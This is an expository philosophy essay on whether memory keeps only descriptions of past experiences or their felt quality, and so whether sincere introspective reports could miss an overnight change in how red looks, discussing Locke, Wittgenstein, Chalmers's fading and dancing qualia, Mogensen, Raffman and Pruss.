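# Propositional and subjective memory: why introspective reports may miss changes in experience

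## What the argument says

A person who says her experience has changed is comparing her present experience with her memory of her past experience. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what memory retains of an experience. Their disagreement matters outside the study of memory because much of what anyone knows about another person's experience comes from that person's reports.

Suppose a woman looks at a red apple on Monday. Overnight something in her changes, and with it what it is like for her to see red things. On Tuesday she looks at the apple again, thinks carefully, and says that it looks as it always did. If she is sincere and attentive, what in her could have revealed the change?

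On Tuesday, the woman can compare her present experience only with what her memory supplies about Monday, not with Monday's experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) reports that David Hume conceded this point, since a person has no means of comparing a present memory with the sense impression it came from. If her memory supplies the look of Monday's apple, she can compare it with the present look. If it supplies only the fact that the apple looked red, she may have no way to tell whether the look has changed, since the apple strikes her as red on Tuesday as well. Subjective memory is a record that keeps or brings back what an experience was like, so that a person could compare it with a present one. Propositional memory is a record that keeps facts or descriptions but leaves out what the experience was like.

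### Felt quality, reports and functional organization

The felt quality of an experience is what the experience is like for the one who has it. Philosophers also call felt qualities "phenomenal qualities" or "qualia". *Inverted Qualia*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Alex Byrne revised in January 2025, introduces the idea with a person who sees a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one. Seeing the crimson patch is rather like seeing the vermilion one and quite unlike seeing the turquoise one. Felt qualities are the properties that make experiences alike or different in this way.

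"Qualia" also has stronger senses, which have caused much confusion. Frank Jackson used the word for features of mental states that no amount of physical information includes. Daniel Dennett, who rejects qualia, used it for something ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehended. The apple case doesn't depend on either sense. Someone who thinks experience is entirely physical can describe the same case, treating the overnight change as a physical change that the woman's reports don't reflect.

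An introspective report is what a subject says, or would sincerely say, about her own experience. It expresses a belief about the experience, which is different from the experience itself. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, David Chalmers distinguishes an experience, which is characterized by what it is like to have it, from a belief, which has propositional content, something a sentence could state. The apple case depends on the possibility that the belief and the experience can stop matching over time. Some philosophers hold that the two are very close at any one moment. Shabasson (2024) explains in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that one school follows Bertrand Russell in treating knowledge of one's own experience as acquaintance, and that some of its members take acquaintance to be a direct relation to a quality, with no proposition in between. Even if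 the woman knew the look of the apple in this direct way while she was looking at it on Monday, that would not settle how much of that knowledge she still had on Tuesday.

A system's functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. According to Mogensen's more exact definition in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, two systems share their fine-grained functional organization if the same causal dependencies hold among their inputs, outputs and internal states, at a level of detail fine enough to determine exactly the same behavioural capacities. They must also be in corresponding states at the relevant times. Chalmers explains in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that without this last condition, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, though the twin plainly does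 not share his experiences. A functional duplicate of a system has the same fine-grained functional organization but is made of different material.

Speaking is behaviour, so a functional duplicate of the woman would give the same reports as she does. Therefore, if her felt qualities changed while her functional organization stayed the same, none of her reports would reveal the change. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a change is possible, and Chalmers thinks it is not. The apple case is slightly broader because it allows the overnight change to alter part of her functional organization, as long as she says the same things about the apple.

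### The inverted spectrum

The case goes back to a thought experiment that John Locke published in 1689. Suppose that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both sort flowers equally well. Locke held that nobody could ever find out, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, gives the modern version, in which two people's colour experiences differ but have equivalent causal relations to stimuli, other mental states and behaviour.

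Human colour vision is too asymmetrical for a simple swap of colours to stay hidden. Yellows are most vivid at a higher lightness than blues, so a person with the two swapped would judge the most vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid ones she calls "yellow". People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green, and dark yellow looks brown while dark blue still looks blue. Sydney Shoemaker replied by imagining someone who sees only black, white and greys. Ned Block replied that there could be creatures whose colour experience lacks these asymmetries. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue against both that any possible space of colour qualities must be asymmetrical.

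This debate has limited bearing on the apple case. A test for asymmetry concerns how the colours a person sees today relate to one another, which she can judge without recalling yesterday. The test therefore limits which changes could go unnoticed, since they must leave those relations intact or disturb them too little to detect, but it does not show what she would notice by looking back. The apple case also does not require a full exchange of red for green, because any change in how red looks would be enough. Modest differences in how colours look probably already exist between people. Hurvich and colleagues found in 1968 that the light that looked purely green, neither bluish nor yellowish, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres across 50 subjects. These differences are not hidden, however, since a test detected them.

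Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to have been the first to discuss an inversion within one person. He imagined someone who says: "I can't understand it, I see everything red blue today and vice versa." Here Locke's obstacle is gone, since both experiences belong to the same mind. The person does not have to get into another body. He does have to get back to yesterday, and for that he has only his memory. Shoemaker and Block used the case as the start of an argument in four steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inverted qualia sets out:

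1. A person's colour experience could invert overnight, as in Wittgenstein's story.
2. If so, she could afterwards relearn the ordinary use of colour words, calling glowing coal "red" again, while remembering that it used to look very different. She would still tell people about the change.
3. If so, she could then lose her memory of the earlier experiences, and from that point she would behave just as she did before the inversion.
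4. If so, two people could differ in this way from birth and nobody would ever find out.

Shoemaker illustrates the third step with a man called Fred. As Schoettle (2009) summarises the example in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, Fred's inversion at first makes a large difference to his behaviour. The difference shrinks over the years, and eventually he forgets that anything happened.

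The second step assumes that the woman has subjective memory. She remembers what coal used to be like, so she reports the change. The third step has to add amnesia to prevent that report. The argument about memory and introspective reports starts from the suspicion that the amnesia may be unnecessary. If healthy memory never kept the felt quality, she would say as little about that quality as Fred does after he forgets.

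Even so, propositional memory would catch a great many changes. Schoettle describes a man, Perry, whose colours aliens invert every morning with a device on his optic nerve. An experimenter shows him two red cards and then a green one, one at a time. If the aliens switch the device after the first card, Perry says that the first and third cards have the same colour and that the second differs. He could give this answer without any stored redness, just by remembering that the first card looked red, because after the switch the second card looks green to him and the third looks red. The device acts before Perry classifies colours, so it changes his descriptions, and a record of those descriptions shows the change. Wittgenstein's speaker is in the same position. The apple case is harder because the woman still classifies the apple as red, and propositional memory could miss only changes that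 leave descriptions the same.

### Facts, episodes and what they were like

These two sorts of record can seem to match psychologists' distinction between semantic and episodic memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Memory* defines semantic memory as the store of general knowledge about the world, including the meanings of words. Episodic memory holds specific events that a person has lived through, such as her tenth birthday party, and comes with a sense of reliving them. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction in 1972, but De Brigard's *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* traces the idea to Augustine, who separated memories that retain images of things from memories that retain "the facts themselves".

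In Tulving's terms, a person's memory of an event in their own life can be either episodic or semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory gives the example of someone who visited the CN Tower as a child but knows this only because her parents told her later. She remembers semantically that she went. Klein's *Remembering With and Without Memory* describes a man who knows that he went to a Jimi Hendrix concert in high school, and can work out that this was in the 1960s, but can no longer relive the evening.

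If the woman with the apple were like these two, her silence on Tuesday would be easy to understand. But we can suppose that she remembers Monday well as an episode, including the kitchen, the light from the window, the apple in her hand and the sense of having been there. Her memory still may not include the felt quality of the red. Tulving's distinction is primarily about what a memory concerns and how the person came by it, while the distinction between propositional and subjective memory is about the form in which the memory holds its content. An episode could itself be stored as a long, detailed description that includes a time, a place and an "I". The same encyclopedia entry notes that a theory of memory in terms of propositional knowledge covers episodic memory only if episodic representations are propositional. The two distinctions also differ because, on most accounts, semantic memory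 includes some representations that are not propositional. A general sense of how red looks, tied to no particular day, might be one of them.

The sense of reliving an experience also does not establish what a person has retrieved. Tulving later called this sense autonoetic consciousness and treated it as necessary for episodic memory. De Brigard argues that it is a contingent feature of how people retrieve memories and that episodic memory can occur without it. Klein takes nearly the opposite view and reserves the word "memory" for content that comes with a direct feeling of having lived through it, but he also holds that this feeling accompanies the content and can be separated from it. On either view, a person might feel as if she were back in the kitchen on Monday while retrieving only the fact that the apple was red, and not how it looked to her.

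Some philosophers say that perceptual experience is transparent, meaning that when people attend to it they find only the things they perceive. *Recall the memory argument for inner awareness* concludes that, if this is true, people can remember how the world appeared during an episode but not how the experience itself appeared. "How it looked" would then refer to the apple's appearance. The woman would remember the apple's colour, but she could not separately recall and inspect her earlier experience of that colour.

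Philosophers already use "propositional memory" for roughly what psychologists call semantic memory. Teroni, for example, writes of "semantic-propositional memory" in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*. In the argument about the apple, "propositional memory" instead means any record that keeps only descriptions, including a record of an episode.

### The argument and the answers to it

To tell that the apple looks different, the woman has to compare Tuesday's experience with something she has kept from Monday's. If she has kept only a description, and she describes Tuesday's experience the same way, she will find no difference. She will then sincerely report that nothing has changed, even though the felt quality of red has.

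The argument has no single author. As assembled here it joins premises that different authors hold, often for purposes of their own, and the contrast between "propositional" and "subjective" memory is a convenient label that belongs to none of them. Most of the disagreement is over what she could notice, and there are four main answers:

- She would notice. A rational and attentive person can notice any significant change in her experience (the noticing principle), so the story as told could not happen to her. Chalmers relies on an idea of this kind in his thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips.
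- She keeps only a description. Her report on Tuesday is then just what one should expect, and it is no evidence that the felt quality stayed the same.
- She rebuilds the past with her present brain. When she recalls Monday's apple she does have an experience of red, but she produces it with the machinery she has on Tuesday, so the remembered apple may have changed along with the seen one.
- She keeps something sensory. Some trace of how the apple looked survives the night in a form that she can set against the present look, and how much she notices depends on how fine and how durable the trace is.

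The answers differ in the role they give memory, but each assumes that the felt quality either changed overnight or did not. Some philosophers, considering the four-step argument above, doubt that there is always such a fact to notice. After the amnesia of the third step, the person has no sense that anything is amiss, so perhaps nothing is, and her felt qualities have gone back to what they were. The second step raises a similar problem. The person uses colour words spontaneously, exactly as before, but seems to recall that everything once looked radically different. It is not obvious that she should trust this memory rather than suspect that she has misremembered. Block thinks that these criticisms can be met, though he also devised a different thought experiment to avoid them. In the case of the apple, the doubt is whether anything could make it true that the way red looks to the woman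 changed on Monday night, if neither her memory nor anything else about her would ever count for or against it.

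## The view that a rational person would notice

If the noticing principle is true, the woman with the apple can trust her Tuesday report that nothing has changed. Chalmers defends the principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where he argues that experience depends on a system's functional organization and not on what the system is made of. Memory is not his subject in that paper.

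Chalmers concludes that every functional duplicate of a conscious system has experiences with exactly the same felt qualities, a principle he calls organizational invariance. He accepts that one can describe, without contradiction, a duplicate that experiences nothing or one that sees blue where the original sees red, but he holds that the laws of nature in the actual world rule out both. He thinks appeals to intuition have produced only a stand-off. Block thought it bizarre to suppose that the people of China would give rise to a group mind by interacting as the parts of a brain do. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do. He therefore argues indirectly, by supposing that duplicates with different or missing experiences could exist and working out what would follow.

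### Fading qualia

Suppose a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, experiences nothing. A long series of small changes would turn Chalmers into Robot. First, a silicon chip replaces a single neuron, with the same electrical and chemical inputs and outputs. Another chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. The replacements continue until no neurons remain. Because the functional organization never changes, every system in the series behaves the same way. At a basketball game, each would exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms.

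Experience must disappear somewhere along the series, either all at once or little by little. Chalmers considers an abrupt loss very unlikely. Replacing a single neuron with its chip would eliminate a rich field of experience, and an experimenter could turn the whole field off and on by swapping the two back and forth. No known law of nature involves such a jump, and any place for it, such as the halfway mark, would be arbitrary. Mogensen notes that experience switching on and off may be less strange than it sounds. Ordinary consciousness may itself consist of discrete frames with gaps between them, which people would not notice because they are not conscious during them.

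Mogensen also discusses Sebastián and Martínez's attempt to show how a smooth law could produce an abrupt loss of experience. In their model, the vividness of an experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L reflects the number of active neurons. Once L falls below −1/4, vividness can no longer settle at a positive value and falls to zero, so near that threshold the loss of very few neurons would extinguish a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every intermediate value as it falls.

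The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a system about halfway along the series, whose experience has dimmed but not gone. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and many shades that differ for Chalmers look the same to Joe. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Yet he talks about vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. People do lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't usually believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does but is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that Robot has experiences after all.

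Some of Joe's errors don't involve memory. If he says that two uniforms differ in shade when they look the same to him, he is wrong about his experience at that moment. It is less clear what he gets wrong when he calls pale pink "bright red". Chalmers uses "red experience" to mean the kind of colour experience he usually has when he looks at red objects, and a person needs some record of earlier experiences to know what is usual. Replying that paleness is obvious even without a comparison would require Chalmers to assume that people are right about how vivid an experience is in absolute terms, which is a stronger assumption than that they can tell two shades apart.

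In John Searle's version of the replacement, the patient knows what is happening. As the silicon spreads, his field of experience shrinks. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but to his horror he hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object. He thus has true beliefs about his experience, but they have no effect on what he does.

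Chalmers answers that the system has no room for these beliefs. On any view except a very strong dualism, a new belief must make a difference to some process in the system, even if it never affects behaviour. But the remaining neurons are doing what they did when they supported thoughts about a basketball game, and the chips are doing what the lost neurons did. Nothing in the system could be the patient's amazement or his wish to cry out. If Chalmers is right, the patient sincerely believes what he says and isn't struggling to say something else. Searle also assumes that the patient can tell how much of his experience has gone, which he could hardly do without remembering how things were.

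### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a duplicate that sees blue where the original sees red. Systems partway between the two would see intermediate colours. They could still experience every distinction they claim to, as intensely as they claim, so none of them would be badly wrong about its present experience. Chalmers needs a different argument for this case.

Suppose that Chalmers sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon duplicate sees blue. Ten steps lead from him to the duplicate, and in each one chips replace another tenth of the brain. Ten differences too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so the systems before and after at least one step must have experiences different enough that a person who had both would notice. For simplicity, Chalmers takes himself to be one of these two systems, calls the other Bill,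 and assumes that one sees red and the other blue. They differ physically only in that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one.

Now an experimenter builds a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. A switch determines whether the silicon circuit or Chalmers's own neural circuit interacts with the rest of his brain. At first the silicon circuit is idle, and Chalmers sees a red apple. When the experimenter flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over, and Chalmers becomes just like Bill apart from an idle piece of neural tissue. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers now sees blue. If the experimenter flips the switch back and forth, red and blue "dance" before Chalmers's eyes.

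Chalmers would not react at all, even though he is looking straight at the apple with his full attention when the colour he experiences changes completely. His functional organization develops exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch, so he doesn't jump, exclaim or even lose his train of thought. Here too, the system has no room for a new judgement that his colours have just flipped.

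Limiting the switch to a tenth of the brain avoids replacing too much of him at once. If half the brain changed over, someone could say the switch had created a new person, who would naturally notice no change. Chalmers thinks the limit might go as high as 20 or 25 per cent. He also points out that colour experience may depend mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, in which case a full change from red to blue would need only a small replacement.

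### The principle and its defence

The switch story contains no contradiction. If felt qualities can differ between functional duplicates, the flip changes what Chalmers experiences, and if noticing is a matter of functional organization, he doesn't notice. This is a problem only given Chalmers's further premise that "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change," provided one is rational and paying attention. Someone who rejects this premise can accept everything else in the story, including the dancing colours.

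The premise covers only significant changes. There may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each indistinguishable from its neighbours, and Chalmers concedes that his argument doesn't rule out differences that small between functional duplicates. It also doesn't rule out a change at the edge of the visual field, where the person isn't paying attention. He finds neither possibility attractive, since it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed small inversions but not large ones, or if a green patch at the edge of vision turned back to red as soon as someone attended to it.

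Chalmers accepts the principle mainly because of what would follow if it were false. The molecules in a person's neurons change all the time while the neurons' function stays the same. Evolution would tend to keep that function stable, but there would be no selection pressure to keep the neurons' other properties stable. If felt qualities depended on those other properties, everyone's experience might be shifting constantly, with red turning to blue and back without anyone reporting a change. Chalmers says people don't take this possibility seriously because they assume they would notice.

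This shows what we would have to accept if we gave up the principle, but not that the principle is true. Chalmers also presents the principle as supported by experience, since in every familiar case conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately when they are neither distracted nor irrational. But people can only report changes they notice, so a change that nobody could notice would go unreported and never become a familiar counterexample. The familiar cases would look the same even if such changes happened every night. Chalmers expects that if someone really built the switch, he would report a constant red and become more convinced of his view, but the set-up guarantees that report whether or not the red stayed constant.

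### Denied blindness and missed changes

Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. If they have no visual experience, as seems likely, then conscious people can be completely wrong about an entire kind of experience. Chalmers replies that these patients' capacity to form beliefs is impaired, so they might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. The principle is only that a rational person with unimpaired faculties can't be so badly mistaken. Joe, by contrast with the patients, draws sensible inferences and shows no sign of confabulation.

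Block doubts that Joe's faculties are unimpaired. In Mogensen's account of the objection, the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are misfiring completely, and it would be natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers says Joe cannot have a pathology because his functional organization matches that of a healthy man. Block answers that this begs the question, because they disagree about whether functional organization settles everything that matters here. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about self-knowledge need a firmer basis, but he thinks something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

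Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2010 that healthy people make comparably large errors. Some say that at any moment they experience a wide, detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feel of their shoes. Others say that they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel takes this to be a real disagreement about experience, not just about words, and he doubts that people's experiences differ so much. If he is right, at least one side is badly wrong about its own experience. The error is easy to explain, because people who check whether they feel their shoes may produce the feeling by checking, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light.

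Schwitzgebel cites change blindness against the dancing argument. People often fail to notice large changes in what they see. Someone may go on talking after a brief interruption without realizing that a different person is now standing in front of him. If ordinary experience is rich in detail, his experience has changed a good deal without his noticing. In many of these cases the person was not attending to the thing that changed, but Schwitzgebel doubts that this is true of all of them. He adds that the switch in the dancing argument is designed to defeat introspection. Suppose, as a crude model, that people examine their visual experience with a module at the front of the brain that receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If someone alters the back of the brain so that experience changes but those signals stay exactly the same, the module will unsurprisingly detect no change.

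*What Panpsychists Should Reject* replies to the first of these points. In change blindness, people miss changes they could have noticed, and they usually see them once they know where to look. By contrast, a man attending to the colour of the apple would never detect the flip, however hard he tried. The distinction is good, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's point about the module, because he is explaining why a change might be impossible to detect.

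According to *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, the work on change blindness led Chalmers to concede in 2010 that the dancing argument was "something less than a reductio". He still relied on the fading argument. In a later discussion he explained that a person with dancing qualia makes only momentary errors, which the massive switching in the brain at that moment could explain, whereas Joe's errors in the fading case are huge and never stop. The same paper replies that the experimenter could leave the switch alone after one flip. In its example, a woman named Marta has a terrible headache that vanishes with the flip, but she goes on believing that her head hurts for as long as the new circuit stays connected.

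Marta's case shows how a single flip can produce a lasting error, but it depends on pain giving way to no pain. In the apple case, if red gives way to some other colour quality and stays that way, the woman's judgements about her present experience soon contain little error. She sees distinctions where she says she does, and she applies "red" to the same objects as everyone else. Her remaining mistake is to think that red looked the same on Monday. The fading argument depends on people's accuracy about their present experience, so even if it succeeds, it does not show that she would avoid this mistake.

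### Mogensen's reply to the fading argument

Mogensen tries to answer the fading argument without assuming that anyone is badly wrong about his own experience. He denies that Joe sees pale pink. Some biological theories hold that an experience simply is a certain pattern of activity across the brain. On such a theory, the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is activity in a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that his admirers convert to gold bit by bit. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, halfway through the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other.

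One theory of vagueness makes this more exact. Suppose one acceptable boundary for "brain" allows up to 40 per cent silicon and another allows up to 60. A half-silicon system has the experience on the second boundary but not the first, so the statement that it has the experience is neither true nor false. As the share of silicon grows, the system counts as a brain on fewer boundaries, and the statement gradually becomes less true. It isn't true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience, but since every boundary is crossed at some replacement, it is still true on this theory that some replacement did.

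Mogensen also argues that an abrupt end would not be absurd. If you wrote the same sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again down a page, pressing more lightly each time, the writing would fade until it disappeared, but the last legible line would still describe bright yellow socks. Similarly, an experience might keep presenting bright uniforms while whatever carries that content decays. Mogensen adds that if experience is even mostly transparent, Joe would find it very hard to notice a decay that didn't change what his experience presents.

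The reply also needs Mogensen's assumption that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a wider pattern that binds the whole together. Without this assumption, if an experimenter replaced all the neurons for vision first, Joe might lose all visual experience while keeping his other experiences and insisting that he could see. Chalmers accepts a similar holism about consciousness, with some caveats. Victor Lamme's theory offers a reason to reject holism, since it holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for report, so the theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's claim that people judge their experiences accurately. In the 2024 working-paper version, Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but goes back and forth about holism.

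Even if both assumptions are right, they do not help someone who thinks the woman could miss a change in how red looks. Mogensen holds that Joe makes no mistake because he has no different experience to be wrong about. But in the apple story, the woman does have a different experience on Tuesday.

### What noticing a change requires

As in the apple case, a person needs some record of the red to notice that it has turned to blue, unless they register the moment of change. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change, so they make recollection part of their reply to Chalmers. Chalmers assumes that the subject can compare the new colour with the old, but he gives no account of the memory this would require.

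The switch story makes this easy to overlook because the change happens instantly, while the observer is paying attention. Chalmers says that this immediacy makes dancing qualia harder to accept than fading qualia. A person might notice a sudden flip much as she notices a flicker, with a trace of the red that lasts only a moment. The woman with the apple was asleep when her experience changed, so she would need a trace that lasted until morning. To notice the change in Chalmers's worry about drifting molecules, a person would need an even longer-lasting memory, since the drift could be too slow to notice from one day to the next and yet add up to a large change over the years.

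*Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes the subject of such a case as not believing that anything unusual has happened in his experiential life. This belief concerns his past as well as his present, and he could base it on either subjective or propositional memory.

In the switch story, better memory would not help him notice the change. Even if a perfect trace of the earlier red survived in an untouched part of his brain, no process could act on the mismatch, because the flip doesn't change his functional organization. But his failure to notice would be as incredible as Chalmers says only if healthy people had subjective memory of colours and could check new experiences against it. It would not be incredible if their memory of colours is only propositional.

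## The view that memory keeps only a description

If the woman with the apple keeps only a description of Monday's experience, then her report on Tuesday that nothing has changed needs no special explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. To report that an experience has changed, a person must compare the present experience with a record of the earlier one.
2. The woman's record says that the apple looked red on Monday. It leaves out what red was like.
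3. On Tuesday she still classes the apple's new look as "red".
4. Her comparison therefore sets "red" against "red", finds no difference and leaves her with nothing to report.

On this account, her memory works normally and holds on Tuesday everything it held on Monday evening. The conclusion follows if she has no other source of information about Monday. Psychologists and philosophers have argued a good deal over step 2, the claim about the record, but they have discussed step 3 less, although the argument fails without it.

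### The propositional theory of storage

In the early 1970s some psychologists argued that the mind stores knowledge as propositions. Pylyshyn (1973), in *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain*, criticised researchers who treated the mental image as a form that memories take. He argued that to explain what a person knows, psychologists must posit abstract structures that are "essentially conceptual and propositional, rather than sensory or pictorial". He thought "symbolic descriptions" was a better name for these structures than "images". He also thought it seriously misleading to compare mental images to pictures, especially because the comparison suggests that an image is something to look at.

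Anderson and Bower (1973) built a general theory of memory on a similar idea. In *Human Associative Memory* they proposed that all information enters memory in "propositional packets". They defined a proposition as a configuration of elements that follows rules of formation and is either true or false.

This definition is the best theoretical support for step 2. The look of the apple, like its weight, can't be true or false, though the statement "The apple looked red" can. So if only propositions enter memory, the woman can store on Monday the fact that the apple had a certain look, but not the look itself.

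The support is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, Anderson and Bower were especially concerned with memory for sentences, and their theory covers tasks such as understanding language, answering questions and drawing inferences. A theory could do well on all of these and still be wrong about how people remember colours. Second, the propositions need not be as coarse as "the apple looked red". Pylyshyn's structures are not accessible to consciousness, so they are not the sentences the woman would speak. One such structure might specify the apple's hue to within a degree. That record would still be a description, but it could allow her to detect changes far smaller than the one from red to blue.

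Someone may object that she can picture the apple she saw on Monday. Pylyshyn (2002) argues that when people "examine" a mental image, they are contemplating what the image is about, some possible state of the visible world, so they can't learn the form of the underlying representation from the experience. Her brain might produce the picture from a description. For the same reason, someone who fails to picture the apple can't conclude that he has stored only a description.

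McGinn, in *Phenomenology of Memory*, makes the kind of inference that Pylyshyn rejects. When the taste of a madeleine brings back a feeling from long ago, as in Proust, McGinn thinks the feeling had stayed in memory and only left consciousness for a time. He thinks this explains why the recollection feels as it does. Pylyshyn would say the recollection could feel that way whatever form the memory was stored in.

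### Raffman's memory constraint

Experiments on shades and pitches bear more directly on how things look and sound. The philosopher Diana Raffman drew attention to them in *On the Persistence of Phenomenology* (1995). People can tell apart many more shades than they can remember. *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011) illustrates this with paint chips. Two similar chips look clearly different side by side, but a person who sees one after the other can't be sure whether they differ. A shopper might choose a chip for his apartment, drop it into a pile of similar chips and be unable to tell which one it was.

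Mandik cites estimates that people can discriminate around ten million colours, while English has eleven basic colour words. Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain*, cites Mandik for the same comparison but gives about thirty words. Neither word count measures memory, since a person might remember a shade she has no word for. A 1955 experiment by Hamwi and Landis provides a better figure. According to Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, it showed that even in ideal conditions, most observers can reliably judge only a few dozen surfaces to be the same or different when they see them at separate times.

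Hearing follows the same pattern. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart. Roden adds that trained musicians naming intervals often overlook tuning errors about as large as the smallest pitch differences listeners can detect.

According to Roden, Raffman's explanation is that the schemas people use to recognise colours leave out fine differences, which makes remembering easier. Someone looking at the shade Red-31 is aware of that exact shade but has no concept that would let her recognise it later. Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, calls this the "memory constraint" and describes it as discrimination without categorization. Raffman used it against philosophers who say that felt qualities seem irreducible to physical facts only because people pick them out with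 special recognitional concepts. She argued that if people have no such concept for Red-31, these concepts can't explain what it is like to see it.

Suppose the apple looks Red-31 to the woman on Monday and Red-32 on Tuesday. If her memory has kept only "red", she will miss the difference, though she would see it at once if she could put the two looks side by side. Raffman's evidence supports the argument well for small changes like this one. But it concerns how precise the record is, not whether the record is a description. She would also miss the difference if her memory had kept a blurred image of Monday's red, and she might notice it if her memory had kept a description that gave the hue as a number.

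Mandik and Papineau also doubt that the loss happens in memory. Mandik defends the view that people's colour experiences are no finer than the concepts they apply to them, and he reconstructs Raffman's case as an argument against it. A viewer sees one shade of blue and, after a short delay, a slightly different one. The two experiences differ. If she had a concept of the first shade, she would remember it a few seconds later, but she can't tell the second shade from the first, so she hasn't remembered the first. She therefore experienced a shade for which she had no concept.

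Mandik accepts the link between concepts and memory as a generalization about short delays. It can't be a strict requirement for having a concept because, as Philippe Chuard pointed out, an amnesiac might identify a triangle without being able to say that she had seen that shape before. But Mandik denies that the two experiences differed. Each chip may look simply light blue when seen alone, and one may look darker than the other only when they are side by side. This means the same chip must look different alone than it does beside the other, but context is known to have such effects. In normal lighting, a single chip can look grey or bright yellow depending on what surrounds it. Mandik presents the reply as a first approximation that still faces problems.

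Papineau similarly suggests that the visual system sorts single surfaces into roughly a hundred colours, and that a separate process registers how two adjacent surfaces differ. Looking at two neighbouring shades of orange could then be exactly like looking at another such pair a few shades away. The figure of a hundred is only illustrative, and Papineau allows that people may have finer responses to single surfaces but fail to retain them.

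If Mandik or Papineau is right, Raffman's pairs of shades don't show that memory drops felt qualities, because the look of an apple seen alone was never that fine-grained. The woman would also have fewer changes to miss, since an overnight shift from Red-31 to Red-32 wouldn't alter how an apple looks to her when she sees it alone. The argument would need a larger change, from one of Papineau's hundred responses to another, and a larger change is more likely to affect how she describes the apple.

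Even if most people's memories are coarse, some people's may not be. In *Consciousness and the limits of memory*, Gottlieb (2018) argues that people with highly superior autobiographical memory and savants with prodigious visual memory may be able to remember the same content they originally perceived. By content he means what an experience represents, and he thinks even these memories lack the sense that the object is right there. He adds that neither group settles the matter alone and that some details of the savant cases are unclear. Still, the cases count against treating step 2 as a law of human memory.

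### How quickly a pain fades

In *Fading knowledge of qualia*, Pruss (2021) describes forgetting what a pain felt like. He knows what the pain feels like while his stubbed toe hurts, but after it stops, this knowledge gradually fades, perhaps within a few minutes, until he has very little idea what it felt like. He remembers throughout that he stubbed his toe and that it hurt, as one would expect if the lasting record were a description.

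But Pruss says he can also still think of the pain as "that experience" and tell whether another pain is like it. If he is right, he keeps a record good enough for comparison even after he forgets what the pain was like. The record might be a fuller description, such as "sharp, then throbbing", or a sensory trace that he can no longer bring to mind but that still affects his judgement when a similar pain arrives. If memory keeps such a trace, the woman with the apple might sense that something was different without being able to recall Monday's red.

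A commenter on Pruss's post compared the fading to a magnetic tape that loses its peaks. On this view, the record stays sensory as it weakens, and no description replaces it. Pruss replied that this doesn't explain why the fading is a loss of knowledge. He had raised the case as a worry for physicalists, since a person could know every physical fact about the pain while his knowledge of how it felt faded.

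The observation comes from one person, Pruss, who says he is among the people without vivid memories of pain. It is also slightly awkward as evidence for step 2. To notice that his knowledge has faded, he has to compare it with what he knew a few minutes before, which requires some record of how well he knew it.

### Why she still says "red"

Suppose the apple on Tuesday has the felt quality that blue things used to have for the woman. According to step 3, she still classifies it as "red". Whether she would depends on what guides her when she classifies a colour.

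If the felt quality guides her, she will call the apple "blue" as soon as she sees it, without recalling Monday. Over the years she has learned to use that word for things with the look the apple now has. She needs to know what "blue" means, but that knowledge is not a record of how the apple looked on a particular day. Descriptions alone are then enough to expose the change, as with Perry and his coloured cards, so a memory that keeps only descriptions can't by itself explain why she reports no change.

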